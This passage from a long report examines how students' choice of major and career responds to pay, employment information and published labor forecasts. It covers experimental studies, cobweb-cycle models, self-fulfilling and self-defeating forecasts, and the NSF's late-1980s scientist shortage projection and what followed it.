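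Some of this response happens before college begins. *The Effect of the Business Cycle on Freshman Major Choice* (Bradley, 2012) used a national survey that students fill in before their first classes. After downturns, fewer freshmen were undecided, and more of those with a plan chose technology, business, engineering or health.

Recessions probably change what students value as well as what they know. Engineering paid more than education in good years too, and most students could have found that out. Unemployment may lead them to look harder at differences in pay or to care more about a secure income. A frightening general outlook could therefore push students toward well-paid fields even if it gave no information about particular fields.

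### Computer science after the dot-com crash

Enrollment in a field can fall sharply when its industry does badly for a few years. Shares in internet companies began to collapse in March 2000, and technology firms cut jobs over the next few years. According to the Computing Research Association, the number of new computer science majors at US departments that grant doctorates fell by about half between 2000 and 2007.

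The number of graduates took much longer to respond. US colleges awarded about 59,000 bachelor's degrees in computer and information sciences in 2003–04, four years after the crash began, according to Department of Education figures. Many of those graduates had enrolled near the height of the boom. The number then fell by more than a third, to about 38,000 in 2008–09. By 2010, employment in computer occupations had passed its 2006 level, so the smallest graduating classes arrived when the field had recovered.

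Enrollment fell even though BLS's projections for 2002–12 placed software engineers among the ten fastest-growing occupations. Students could see layoffs, and news stories often predicted that programming jobs would move to India. Enrollment figures alone can't show whether students were responding to the layoffs, the predictions or both, but they do suggest that a favorable projection does little to keep students in a field while its graduates are struggling to find work.

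### Experiments that give students the facts

Experiments can separate the effect of information from the effect of the job market. Researchers ask students how likely they are to choose each major, show them facts about pay or jobs, and ask again. The job market does not change between the two answers, so any difference should come from the information or the survey itself.

The economists Matthew Wiswall and Basit Zafar ran an experiment at New York University that changed how much students expected to earn in different majors. *The Effect of Labor Market Information on Community College Students' Major Choice*, by Baker, Bettinger and colleagues, reports Wiswall and Zafar's main result. Students who expected to earn 1 percent more in a major had about 2 percent higher odds of choosing it. When the experiment raised expected earnings by 1 percent, the odds rose by only 0.28 percent. The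 most likely reason for the gap is that students who like a major also tend to be optimistic about what it will pay them, so much of the apparent effect of pay would come from liking the subject.

Baker and colleagues ran an experiment in 2014 with 376 students at two California community colleges, where most programs last two years or less. Many knew little about the job market. Only 13 percent correctly ranked four broad groups of majors by salary. On average, students overestimated salaries by 13 percent and underestimated the chance of having a job by almost a quarter.

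The researchers then gave students hypothetical figures for two groups of majors and asked how their plans would change. A 1 percent higher salary raised the stated probability of choosing a major by 1.4 to 1.8 percent. A 1 percent higher chance of employment raised it by 0.2 to 0.6 percent, though this effect was not always statistically significant. The pay estimates are probably upper limits, because students were prompted to change their answers and could do so without consequence.

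In *Opening the Black Box of College Major Choice*, Ersoy and Speer (2022) tested how 259 freshmen at Loyola Marymount University in Los Angeles responded to a wider range of facts. Each student saw seven sets of information in random order, on topics such as course difficulty, the share of women in the major, and graduates' jobs and earnings. Most of the career figures came from surveys of the university's own graduates. After each set, students restated their chances of graduating in each of eight groups of majors.

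The set on employment and earnings changed students' answers most, by an average of 1.9 percentage points per group of majors. Among the individual facts, earnings had no significant effect, but employment did. A student whose estimate of the chance of a job right after graduation rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely students' initial estimates varied) became 0.29 percentage points more likely to choose the major. Puzzlingly, the same rise for employment ten years later made students 0.47 points less likely to choose it, and this effect was more statistically reliable. Both results came mainly from women. Ersoy and Speer suggest that women may associate long-run employment with having fewer children, but students' answers to questions about family did not confirm this.

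Pay may still matter to students, even though information about earnings had little effect in the experiment. One possible reason, from an earlier draft by Ersoy and Speer, is that students' estimates of earnings were already right on average. They underestimated the chance of being employed by about 17 percentage points at graduation and 24 points ten years later, so the employment figures were news to them. The experiment also had no control group, and students answered the same question about majors ten times, so some changes in their answers may reflect fatigue or a wish to please the researchers.

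*Job Security and the Informed Major Choice of U.S. University Students* (Ruder and Van Noy, 2017) reports the largest of these experiments, a survey of nearly 3,000 students at a large public university system. Some students, chosen at random, saw only the median earnings for six fields. The others also saw unemployment rates, the range of earnings and graduates' views of their own job security. The extra information made students more optimistic about job security in health care and education, which they had underrated, and less optimistic about it in STEM fields, which they had overrated. It did not change the major they expected to complete.

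All four experiments measured what students said they would do. Ruder and Van Noy cite a 2014 study by Kerr and colleagues that recorded actual choices and had a similar result. In that study, information had a large effect on expected earnings but no effect on what students went on to study.

### Why beliefs move more than choices

Students often have stronger reasons than pay for their choices. In Baker and colleagues' survey, the chance of choosing a major had a correlation of 0.63 with expected enjoyment of it, 0.48 with expected grades and only 0.09 with expected salary. In Ruder and Van Noy's survey, 90 percent of students rated job security as essential or very important, but a student can want a secure job and still refuse to spend four years on a subject that seems dull.

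Ability also limits students' choices. In Ersoy and Speer's experiment, women with lower high school grades moved away from majors that turned out to be harder than they had thought. Good news about engineering jobs is unlikely to attract students who expect to fail the mathematics.

Many students have also chosen a major by the time researchers give them information. About a third of the freshmen in Ersoy and Speer's study were already 100 percent certain of their major in their first semester. Only 12 percent of these students changed any of their answers after seeing facts on employment and earnings, compared with 50 percent of the rest. University records showed that 78 percent of recent freshmen had declared a major on arrival, and that only 19 percent of those had switched by the start of their third year. Ruder and Van Noy explain their own result the same way, since most of their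 students were nearly certain of their major.

Students only partly believe what they read. Ersoy and Speer's freshmen moved their estimates between a third and two-thirds of the way toward the figures they saw, which is reasonable because the figures described other people. The effect of the information shrinks when students update their estimates only partway, and again when they choose a major. Suppose a student expects to earn $50,000 in a major, learns that graduates earn $60,000, and raises the estimate to $55,000, an increase of 10 percent. If Wiswall and Zafar's result applies, a student with a 20 percent chance of choosing that major would now have a chance of about 20.4 percent.

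The small responses to information in experiments are compatible with the large responses to real changes in the job market, because a field can grow quickly while most students ignore it. If 5 percent of students choose a field, a 10 percent rise in its intake requires only one student in every 200 to change plans. Real changes also last longer than a survey and affect more than a student's beliefs. They reach parents and advisers, can make a student more anxious about money, and sometimes come with more places or funding. A published forecast gives students only information, as the experiments do, unless news coverage and conversation repeat it for years.

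### Workers who already have the skills

Trained people can respond to a shortage long before new students graduate. When NIH funding surged, the number of postdoctoral researchers (scientists in temporary posts after their doctorate) rose quickly. Blume-Kohout and Clack note that most of the increase came from people who had earned their doctorates abroad and moved to the United States for the jobs. Trained people can also leave a field. The National Academies chapter gives the example of physicists who could not find suitable jobs in physics and went to work in finance, where employers could use their mathematics.

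Employers can adapt as well. The same chapter describes how they give engineers' tasks to technicians when engineers are scarce, and move engineers into sales or administration when there are too many. These adjustments can shrink a shortage before any student reacts to it. They work less well in occupations such as medicine, where the law requires a particular qualification. The workers in these examples responded to jobs that existed or had disappeared, so the examples show little about how experienced workers respond to a forecast.

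### How large the response is, and who responds most

| Signal | Response to a 1 percent improvement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| National pay, broad groups of majors | 0.03 to 0.44 percent more students choosing the major | Huntington-Klein and Ackert |
| Demand for a college's graduates, from job advertisements | 1.3 percent more degrees | Conzelmann and colleagues |
| Pay of biomedical scientists | 3.4 percent more new graduate students | Blume-Kohout and Clack |
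| Student's own expected earnings, changed by an experiment | 0.28 percent higher odds of choosing the major | Wiswall and Zafar, as reported by Baker and colleagues |
| Hypothetical salary | 1.4 to 1.8 percent higher stated chance of choosing the major | Baker and colleagues |

No single elasticity is typical, because the studies measure different signals and different choices. For broad groups of majors, a 10 percent rise in pay probably increases the number of students by less than 5 percent. A 10 percent rise in the number of jobs can increase it by more than 10 percent. The response may be several times larger in a narrow field, where students can switch from a closely related subject and a few hundred people make a visible difference. But the table has only one estimate of this kind, for biomedical science, and the large effect of NIH funding suggests that paid training places may matter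 as much as salaries.

The number of degrees awarded responds to freshman-year pay about three years later, and the number of doctorates responds to conditions at entry after five years or more. The number of students entering responds much faster, within a year for biomedical graduate students. Enrollment figures are therefore the earliest sign of a coming shortage or glut, well ahead of the number of new graduates.

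Undecided students respond most to information, which suggests that it has the most effect before college. Women respond more than men to unemployment and to job advertisements, although Conzelmann and colleagues found that much of the gap in response to advertisements reflects the different fields that men and women study. Ruder and Van Noy found that labor-market information had no special effect on students from poorer families, but they cite an experiment in Chile in which it had a large effect on that group.

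### Official projections as a signal

None of these studies isolates the effect of an official projection. The studies of behavior measure responses to pay, hiring, unemployment and funding at the time students chose. The experiments gave students the outcomes of past graduates or, in Baker and colleagues' case, hypothetical figures. Even Ersoy and Speer's figures for employment after ten years described people who had graduated around 2011, not the prospects of 2025 graduates.

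Ryoo and Rosen's finding that engineering students look ahead is the closest thing to evidence that students respond to future conditions. If students do form expectations, a credible forecast could change them. According to the National Academies chapter, accurate predictions of turning points might influence students' decisions once publicized, but models that good are probably unachievable.

The yearly revisions to BLS projections might allow a direct test of whether forecasts affect students' choices. Researchers could find pairs of occupations with similar pay and job advertisements where BLS cut projected growth for one and left the other's unchanged, then compare enrollment in the majors that lead to them. They could also show one group of students past graduates' outcomes and another group the same outcomes plus a ten-year projection. If the second group's plans changed more, the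 difference would measure the effect of the forecast.

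## How a published forecast can defeat or fulfill itself

A profession can alternate between gluts and shortages for decades, even without forecasts, if students choose it based on its current pay and then take years to train. A published forecast also influences these choices, and it can make the swings smaller or larger depending on how strongly people respond to it.

### The cobweb cycle

The theory of these swings began with farming. When the price of a crop is high, many farmers plant more of it, and the price falls at harvest. According to *Cobweb Theory, Market Stability, and Price Expectations* (Poitras, 2023), three economists published the theory in 1930, apparently independently. It is called cobweb theory because of the pattern the swings trace on a graph of supply and demand.

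In a cobweb cycle, a profession alternates between glut and shortage because people choose it based on current conditions but enter the job market years later. The economist Richard Freeman applied this theory to professions including law, in *Legal Cobwebs* (1975), and engineering, in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976).

Suppose that 1,000 engineers graduate each year and start at $80,000. Demand then jumps, as it did when the United States founded NASA in 1958. The market would balance again at 1,100 graduates a year starting at $90,000, but a degree takes four years. Assume that each extra $100 of starting pay attracts one more student, and that each extra graduate lowers starting pay by $80.

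| Years after the jump in demand | Graduates per year | Starting pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 1,000 | $98,000 |
| 4–7 | 1,180 | $83,600 |
| 8–11 | 1,036 | $95,100 |
| 12–15 | 1,151 | $85,900 |

For four years employers compete for the same 1,000 graduates and complain of a shortage. The high pay attracts 1,180 students, and when they graduate, pay drops and people talk of a glut. The low pay then discourages students, leading to the next shortage. The National Academies' *Cobweb Model of the Engineering Labor Market* describes the same sequence.

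Each swing in this example is four-fifths the size of the one before, so the market slowly settles. If each extra graduate lowered pay by $100, the swings would stay the same size, and at $120 they would grow. Small differences in the numbers can therefore determine whether a market settles. Poitras describes how Umberto Ricci, one of the three founders, examined another economist's estimates for the American potato market. Those estimates implied ever larger swings, but slightly different estimates would have implied swings that held steady or died out.

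*The Situation of Industry and Loss of Interest in Science Education*, a study of German science enrollment, names two conditions for a cobweb cycle in a profession. Universities must be able to take more or fewer students as demand changes, and the labor market must be segmented, so that people trained in other fields cannot easily fill the jobs. Immigration weakens the second condition. The National Academies note that since the United States expanded temporary visas for skilled workers in 1990, the number of engineers has been able to adjust within about a year, which makes the cycles shorter and the changes in pay smaller.

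### Whether students look ahead

Students who looked ahead would not cause a cobweb. In the example, they would realize that a starting salary of $98,000 could not last. About 1,100 would enroll each year from the start, and pay would settle at $90,000 as soon as they graduated. Economists call this rational expectations, the assumption that people use the information they have and do not keep making the same mistake.

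Several studies favor this view, but most are weak evidence. Nobody records students' forecasts of future pay, so *Occupational Choice under Uncertainty* (Siow, 1984) assumed that the forecasts were rational, and its results therefore cannot do much to confirm that assumption. *Rationality and the Decision to Invest in Economics* (Hoffman and Low, 1983) tested the assumption on economists' own career choices and could not reject it, but economists may be more likely than most people to behave as economic theory predicts.

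Another study from the same period, by Zarkin, found that people deciding whether to teach consider future conditions. Looking ahead is fairly easy in teaching, because the children who will be in school in five years have already been born. Even so, Smith, Seaman and Adamov (2021) point out in *Human Capital Investments Among Veterinarians* that Zarkin's results were clearer for elementary than for secondary teachers. Ryoo and Rosen's model of American engineers remains the best evidence for foresight.

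Freeman's view also has support. *Engineering undergraduate enrollment and the engineering labor market*, a thesis, repeated Freeman's analysis for 1948–72 and extended it to 1986. The model tracked enrollment closely, and research spending and engineers' relative starting pay were among the most important factors. But a good fit does not prove that students ignore the future, because current pay is also a reasonable guide to later pay. *The supply of new engineers in Germany* compared the two assumptions using enrollments and starting salaries, and only the model with backward-looking students gave statistically significant results.

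The most direct evidence comes from *Skill Substitution, Expectations, and the Business Cycle* (Leibing, 2026), which used a survey that asked more than 100,000 German students about their expectations shortly before they finished high school and qualified for university. When unemployment was higher, students rated the job prospects of university graduates lower, while their view of apprenticeships hardly changed. They were mistaken, since other research shows that university graduates suffer less in recessions. For each extra percentage point of unemployment, the share of qualified school-leavers who entered higher education within a year was also about 2.1 points lower. Leibing concludes that students project current conditions into the future. The survey asked about university degrees and apprenticeships in general, so it doesn't show how students judge particular professions.

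Smith and colleagues think both theories are probably partly right, and the evidence supports this view. Most students seem to give current conditions too much weight, and some, especially in engineering, also take into account what other students are doing.

Published forecasts could help the first group. In the model in Neugart and Tuinstra's *Endogenous fluctuations in the demand for education*, students may rely on past pay when good information about future pay is hard to get, and enrollment can swing as a result. A reliable free forecast would make that information easier to get, but it would help only if students could not easily work out the same thing themselves. Ryoo and Rosen similarly argue that subsidies for training engineers ahead of demand are misplaced unless policymakers know more about the future than the market does. Official projections are only slightly better than a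 naive guess, which is not encouraging.

### Self-defeating and self-fulfilling forecasts

A self-defeating forecast turns out wrong because people acted on it. A forecast shortage of nurses can be prevented if enough students respond by choosing nursing, and a forecast surplus of pharmacists can be prevented if enough students choose other subjects. Anyone who later scores such a forecast for accuracy will count it as an error, so a poor score does not prove that a forecast did harm, or even that its reasoning was bad.

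A self-fulfilling forecast turns out right because people acted on it. Suppose a famous scientist announces that a branch of chemistry has no future. The best students, who have the most alternatives, leave first. Funders receive weaker proposals and spend their money elsewhere, and universities close courses. Employers who cannot hire chemists move the research abroad or buy software to replace them. The National Academies describe both responses to shortages in their chapter on scientists and engineers. Twenty years later the branch is small and poorly funded. The scientist seems to have been right, although the branch might have thrived if nobody had acted on the forecast.

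Whether a published forecast defeats or fulfills itself depends partly on how people react to one another. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers choosing between two roads are hermits, because each wants the empty one. Bank customers who fear a collapse are trackers, because each wants to withdraw money before the bank runs out. In Palacio-Vera's model, if everyone is a tracker and fully believes a forecast, it comes true even if it had no basis.

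Forecasts are more likely to defeat themselves in professions with a fixed number of jobs, where other entrants are competitors and students have reason to prefer fields that others avoid. They are more likely to fulfill themselves in young research fields, where other entrants also bring funding and colleagues, so a student may sensibly avoid a field that others are leaving.

People may also follow others because they assume the others know more. Cukierman (1986), in *Asymmetric Information and the Electoral Momentum of Public Opinion Polls*, uses this idea to explain why voters may move toward the candidate who is ahead. Poorly informed voters interpret a poll lead as a sign that better-informed voters consider the candidate more able. The lead may only reflect a change in political opinion, but these voters partly mistake it for a difference in ability and add to it. Similarly, a student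 who sees classmates abandoning a field can't easily tell whether they know something about the jobs or have all heard the same forecast.

### When the response is too large

Even a surplus forecast that everyone agrees is correct can do harm if too many people act on it. Suppose a field needs 1,000 entrants a year and is heading for 1,200, so a forecaster announces a 20 percent surplus. Let e be the percentage by which entry falls for each percentage point of announced surplus. Then:

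entrants = 1,200 × (1 − e × 20 ÷ 100)

| e | Entrants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 20% surplus |
| 0.5 | 1,080 | 8% surplus |
| 0.83 | 1,000 | balance |
| 1 | 960 | 4% shortage |
| 2 | 720 | 28% shortage |

At e = 0, nobody responds and the surplus arrives as predicted. At e = 0.83, the response removes the 200 extra entrants. A stronger response is an overshoot, which turns a forecast surplus into a shortage or a forecast shortage into a surplus. At e = 2, 480 people leave and the field ends up 280 short, which is further from balance than the surplus of 200 it would have had without a published forecast.

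A realistic value of e is hard to determine. We can't use the measured responses to pay and job openings directly, because a point of announced surplus is not the same as a 1 percent cut in pay. The value probably also varies between forecasts. A table in a government report may reach a few hundred students, while a prediction by a celebrated scientist may reach almost all students.

Repeated forecasts can produce their own cobweb. Suppose that 1,200 people would enter every year without a forecast, and that each year the forecaster announces the surplus or shortage implied by the latest entry figures. With e = 2, the announced 20 percent surplus leads to a 28 percent shortage. If people respond as strongly to the shortage announcement, 1,872 enter the next year, a surplus of 87 percent. The reports make the swings larger even though the forecaster reports the figures honestly each time.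 With e = 0.5, the surplus goes from 20 percent to 8, then 15, then 11, and settles at 12.5. With e = 0.83, the surplus alternates between 20 percent and zero.

### A forecast that allows for its own effect

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* that a public forecast can be correct even though people react to it, if the forecaster announces the number that will be true after the reaction.

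In the example, suppose the forecaster announces a surplus of P percent. Entry becomes 1,200 × (1 − e × P ÷ 100), and comparing this with the 1,000 entrants needed gives:

actual surplus = 20 − 1.2 × e × P

The forecast is correct when the actual surplus equals the announced surplus, P, which happens when P = 20 ÷ (1 + 1.2 × e). If e = 2, P is 5.9 percent. Announcing that surplus cuts entry by 11.8 percent, from 1,200 to about 1,059, which produces a surplus of 5.9 percent.

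The general proof does not depend on this formula. As Palacio-Vera explains, a correct announcement exists as long as the outcome stays within fixed limits and changes without jumps as the announcement changes. As the announcement rises from the lowest possible outcome to the highest, the real outcome starts at or above the announcement and ends at or below it. Because the outcome never jumps, the two must be equal at some point.

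Herbert Simon made a similar argument about election polls in the same year. Suppose a candidate would win 52 percent of the vote if nobody published a poll, and that each point above 50 in a published poll raises the candidate's vote by half a point. A published figure of 52 percent would then be wrong, because the candidate would get 53, and the correct figure to publish would be 54. If voters instead sympathized with the underdog, so that each point above 50 lowered the candidate's vote by half a point, the correct figure would be about 51.3 percent.

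The proof fails if a small change in the forecast can make the outcome jump. Suppose a ministry closes training programs whenever the forecast surplus reaches 15 percent, the closures cut entry to exactly what the field needs, and nobody else responds to forecasts. The surplus will be 20 percent if the forecaster announces less than 15 percent, and zero if the forecaster announces 15 percent or more, so no announcement can come true. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled an economy in which people trade under uncertainty and found a broader limit. A statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

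To make a correct forecast, the forecaster must also know how many people would enter without it, how many the field needs, and how strongly people will respond, which depends on how many hear the forecast and believe it. If the forecaster assumes e = 2 and announces a 5.9 percent surplus, but the true value of e is 0.5, entry barely changes and the surplus is 16.5 percent. If the forecaster assumes 0.5 and announces a 12.5 percent surplus, but the true value is 2, entry falls to 900 and the field is 10 percent short.

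Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social forecasting are already present in a private forecast, one that nobody else hears. This seems too optimistic for careers, where people's response to a published forecast may be as hard to estimate as the need for workers. Palacio-Vera also doubts that forecasters could learn how much people believe them. In Palacio-Vera's model they don't need to know this if there are enough hermits and people correct their expectations after each mistake, because the system then returns to the same equilibrium whatever the forecaster announces. But in a profession that takes five or ten years to train for, the equilibrium will often move before the system reaches it.

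A false forecast can be more useful than a correct one. At e = 2, the correct announcement still leaves a surplus of 59 people. To balance the field, the forecaster would have to announce an 8.3 percent surplus, knowing there would be none. People who discovered this would probably trust the next forecast less, which would change e. A conditional statement avoids this problem. "If 1,200 people a year keep entering, there will be a 20 percent surplus" stays true however many students leave, though it may frighten them just as much.

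### One student and a whole cohort

If only one of the 1,200 students who read the original forecast chooses another field, 1,199 remain and nothing changes for anyone else. But all 1,200 may act on the same forecast, and 480 of them leave when e = 2, though each one's choice would have been harmless alone.

The students who stay do well, because they graduate into a shortage. A student who knew that e was 2 should therefore have ignored the warning. But if every student reasoned that way, nobody would leave and the surplus would arrive. Each student's best choice depends on what the others do, which none of them can see when choosing.

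A single, widely heard forecast makes this worse because it pushes everyone in the same direction. In Palacio-Vera's traffic example, a jam is much less likely when half the drivers expect one road to be busy and half expect the other road to be. Students who get their ideas about a field from different relatives and teachers make plenty of mistakes, but some of these cancel out.

This suggests the advice to go where others are leaving, which works in the engineering example. Students who enrolled during the first glut, when starting pay was $83,600, graduated into starting pay of $95,100, while those who enrolled when it was $98,000 graduated into a glut. In *Why are wages less stable in skilled professions?*, the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours describes the favorable phase, in which low pay discourages new students and, after some years, the supply of engineers is likely to fall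 below demand again.

The advice to enter a field others are avoiding fails if people are leaving because the work is disappearing. Someone who became a typist in 1990 for this reason would have made a serious mistake. The advice also fails in fields whose funding depends on attracting people, and it would defeat itself if enough students followed it. A good starting salary may also not make up for decades in a field the student dislikes.

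A better rule is to compare the fall in entrants with the fall in demand for workers. If enrollment has dropped by 40 percent and employers seem likely to need only 10 percent fewer people, a student who already likes the field has good reason to enter it. The fall in entrants can usually be found in enrollment figures, but the fall in demand is another forecast, with the usual errors.

### How to tell whether a forecast harmed a field

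A gloomy forecast may prevent a glut by discouraging people from entering a field, so a fall in entry afterward is not evidence of harm. The worry is talent starvation, which happens when a forecast, rather than falling need, pushes the number of entrants below what the field needs and the shortfall is not corrected in time.

To show that a forecast reduced entry to a field, researchers must rule out worse pay or hiring as the cause. The evidence is stronger if entry fell while pay and hiring held steady, if it fell soon after the forecast became widely known, and if similar fields without such a forecast kept their students. Surveys that ask people why they left can also help, although people may name a forecast because it is an easy reason to give.

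Entry must also have fallen below need, not just below its previous level. In the worked example, a drop from 1,200 to 1,080 is an improvement, but a drop to 720 is a problem. But need is also an estimate, often made by the same kind of forecaster whose work is in question. Rising pay and long-unfilled vacancies are better evidence of a shortage, though they may appear only years later, when the smaller classes finish training.

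How long the shortfall lasts matters as much as its size. If people work in the field for 30 years, 1,000 entrants a year maintain a workforce of 30,000. One year's class that is 280 people short reduces the workforce by less than 1 percent, which employers can probably cover with overtime and later retirements. Ten such classes reduce it by more than 9 percent.

The quality of entrants can fall even if their number does not, because training programs can fill their places with weaker applicants when the best ones go elsewhere. The National Academies warn that employers facing a shortage may hire less qualified scientists, which could mean more errors and fewer breakthroughs. Quality could also rise if a gloomy forecast mainly drives away people who were never very interested. Test scores, dropout rates and the number of applicants per place can help show which happened.

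Finally, the field may have caught up. People who already have the skills, including postdoctoral researchers waiting for permanent jobs, can fill gaps quickly until they run out. New students take longer. After ten classes of 720, the field would need ten classes of 1,280 to recover, and it could not train them if universities had closed the programs. A shortage can also end because the work has shrunk to match the people who remain. Vacancies disappear either way, so anyone checking for a recovery has to look at how much work the field is doing as well as how many jobs it is advertising.

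## Shortage forecasts that drew people in

In the late 1980s a leading US funder of research warned that the country was heading for a severe shortage of scientists and engineers. Within a few years, many people with new doctorates could not find the jobs they had trained for. Pharmacy also went from shortage to surplus after 2000. Forecasts probably drew some people into each field, but others came because of real vacancies or funded places, and the evidence separates these causes only roughly.

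### The National Science Foundation's shortfall

The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds much of the basic research at US universities. In 1984, at the White House's request, a small NSF policy office began to study the future supply of scientists, according to *NSF Review* (Wells, 1992), testimony by an official of the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor. In April 1987 the NSF office sent more than 2,000 people a paper called "The Science and Engineering Pipeline", which projected a cumulative "shortfall" of 692,000 bachelor's degrees in natural science and engineering between 1985 and 2010. Later versions gave the figure that became famous, a shortfall of 675,000 by 2006.

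Mervis (1991), in *Congress Presses Probe Into NSF Prediction Of Scientist Shortage*, describes the method, which had three steps:

1. The number of college-age Americans had peaked in the early 1980s and would drop sharply through most of the 1990s.
2. The share of young people earning degrees in these fields, historically 4 to 5 percent, would stay the same.
3. The country would need as many new graduates each year as it had produced in 1984–86, which was a record.

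The shortfall was the earlier annual number of graduates minus the expected number, summed over all the years. Suppose 4 million people turn 22 each year and 5 percent of them earn science degrees, which gives 200,000 graduates. If the age group shrinks to 3.3 million and the share stays the same, there will be 165,000 graduates, a shortfall of 35,000 a year, or 700,000 over twenty years. But if the share rises to 6 percent, there will be 198,000 graduates and almost no shortfall.

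The calculation used no figures on jobs, vacancies or pay. As Wells explained, NSF used "shortfall" to mean the gap between a historical or expected number and the actual or newly expected one. The figure would have been the same even if employers had been laying off engineers. Peter House, who ran the policy office, told an NSF advisory panel in January 1991 that the staff had refused to estimate demand separately because the numbers were too weak. That was a sensible reason not to publish a demand estimate, but also a reason not to publish the shortfall, which depended on an assumption about demand.

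The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, had offered an alternative view in 1985, concluding that the supply of scientists adjusts to demand mainly through market forces and career choices.

### From a working paper to a law

NSF's shortfall figure changed as people repeated it. Marr's *Supplement to Projecting Science and Engineering Personnel Requirements for the 1990s* includes a transcribed table that traces the figure from NSF to a local newspaper. NSF's drafts gave a shortfall of 540,000 by 2000 and 675,000 by 2006. In 1988 a federal task force wrote of as many as 560,000 by 2010. The Chronicle of Higher Education changed the date to 2000, a Women's College Coalition press release raised the number to 750,000, and in 1990 a newspaper in Frederick, Maryland, reported a coming "shortage" of 750,000.

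Erich Bloch, NSF's director, was trying to double the agency's budget. In 1986 he told a Senate committee that even if science kept attracting the same share of students, the country would produce nearly 700,000 fewer graduates over 20 years. Congress cited the shortage in a 1990 education act as a key reason for more spending. House and a colleague later wrote that the shortfall argument had helped justify President Reagan's proposal to double NSF's budget. Raymond Bye, the agency's chief lobbyist, told Mervis that NSF had never tied the number to a request for money, though he accepted that it had probably been useful. Allan Bromley, the president's science adviser, doubted that the shortage was so large but said the prediction had definitely helped the agency's budget.

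### The job market of the early 1990s

NSF also forecast a shortage of people with doctorates. It projected that the number of new PhDs in science and engineering would peak in 1993 and then fall by nearly 17 percent by 2003. In 1990 Richard Atkinson, president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, used NSF's draft figures to warn of a shortfall of several thousand a year. According to the University of California's *Workforce Projections and Job Market Trends for Graduate and Professional Degree Recipients* (1999), universities awarded 26 percent more science and engineering doctorates in 1993 than NSF had projected, and the number rose another 8 percent by 1996.

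Demand was also weaker than NSF had assumed. The National Research Council's *Forecasting Demand and Supply of Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (2000) lists the events that NSF's models missed. A recession cut state and federal budgets for education and research. The Cold War ended, and defense companies needed fewer scientists. Congress abolished mandatory retirement, so professors whom universities had expected to replace stayed in their jobs.

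For most new PhDs, the first half of the 1990s was the worst job market in at least two decades. Still, only 1.7 percent of recent science, engineering and social science PhDs were unemployed in 1993, compared with 6.8 percent of the whole labor force. The weak market mainly affected the kind of work they found. By the mid-1990s more than 70 percent of new PhDs in biology were going into temporary postdoctoral posts and staying longer in them, partly because permanent jobs were scarce.

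A House subcommittee held a hearing on the forecast on April 8, 1992. Wells testified that NSF had named nine people as reviewers of the 1987 paper. Eight of them told the auditors that they had not formally reviewed it, and the ninth could not remember. NSF officials replied that by "review" they had meant "professional interaction". Michael Teitelbaum, then a program director at the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, notes that the investigators also found documents in which NSF's own workforce specialists strongly doubted the shortfall. Sherwood Boehlert, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, compared the prediction to "shouting 'Fire' in a crowded theater".

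### Bowen and Sosa's missing professors

A more careful forecast failed at about the same time. In *Prospects for Faculty in the Arts and Sciences* (1989), the economist William Bowen and Julie Ann Sosa projected a large excess of faculty jobs starting in 1997–2002, with the worst shortages in the humanities and social sciences. Their central estimate, quoted in Bousquet's *The Rhetoric of "Job Market" and the Reality of the Academic Labor System*, was about four candidates for every five positions.

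Unlike NSF, Bowen and Sosa modeled demand. They expected college enrollment to grow, retiring professors to need replacing, and fewer new PhDs to want academic careers. They also assumed that the student-faculty ratio, which may have been at an all-time low in the mid-1980s, would stay at that level or fall further. The highest and lowest of their four demand projections differed by only 8 percent. All four could be wrong in the same direction, but a reader could easily have taken the narrow range as a sign of certainty.

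Forecasters had expected the number of new doctorates in all fields to stay level, but it rose by more than 30 percent between 1986 and 1996. According to the University of California, the total number of college faculty grew by nearly 13 percent from 1991 to 1995, but full-time faculty grew by less than 3 percent and the number of newly hired full-time faculty fell by nearly 8 percent. Bowen and Sosa had projected how many students there would be to teach, but colleges taught them with cheaper part-time faculty. Among humanities PhDs who graduated between 1988 and 1992, 14 percent were working part time or outside their field against their wishes in April 1993. Times Higher Education's *US humanities PhDs can't get academic jobs* quotes one recent English PhD who called the promised shortage "the Big Lie".

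### How much of the growth came from the forecasts

The University of California's planners attribute the rise in doctorates partly to the predictions of shortage, and Bromley worried at the time that the smartest students would follow the numbers. But the timing limits how much the forecasts can explain. A science doctorate takes about six years, so most people who finished in 1993 had started by 1987, when NSF first published its paper and before the wave of press coverage in 1989 and 1990. The 26 percent excess in 1993 must have come mostly from students who were already enrolled, and the planners say that NSF had probably undercounted them.

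Students who started after reading about the shortage in 1989 or 1990 would have finished in 1995 or later. The forecasts could therefore explain some of the 8 percent growth between 1993 and 1996, and perhaps a little of the earlier growth if they persuaded students not to drop out. Other things could also explain it:

- **Research funding.** In 1991 almost two-thirds of the science graduate students who relied mainly on federal money worked as research assistants on grants, according to the *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1993), a federal review. Only 6 percent of all science graduate students relied mainly on federal fellowships or traineeships, which are the programs an agency would expand if it wanted more scientists. The National Research Council cites a 1995 study by Massy and Goldman, who saw the demand for assistants as an important reason why universities produced more PhDs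 than they hired.
- **Foreign students.** In 1983 about 20 percent of science doctorates and 55 percent of engineering doctorates went to people who were not US citizens. Teitelbaum points out that US universities recruit and pay students from countries such as China and India, who often cannot afford an American medical or law school. A funded place was probably a stronger attraction for them than a forecast.

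The end of the Cold War explains why jobs disappeared, but not why more students enrolled. The effect of funding is harder to separate from that of the forecast, because NSF's supporters used the forecast to argue for more money, some of which paid for graduate students. The forecast may have added more PhDs through this funding than by changing what students believed.

The response to the weak job market is easier to see. Between 1991 and 1996, the number of students starting graduate school fell by 15 percent in the physical sciences and 20 percent in engineering. These figures include master's students, and enrollment fell in many other fields too. But the decline began while Congress was still debating the predicted shortage, which suggests that students paid more attention to how recent graduates were faring than to the forecasts.

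My best reading of the numbers would be a small direct effect on enrollment.

### Pharmacists

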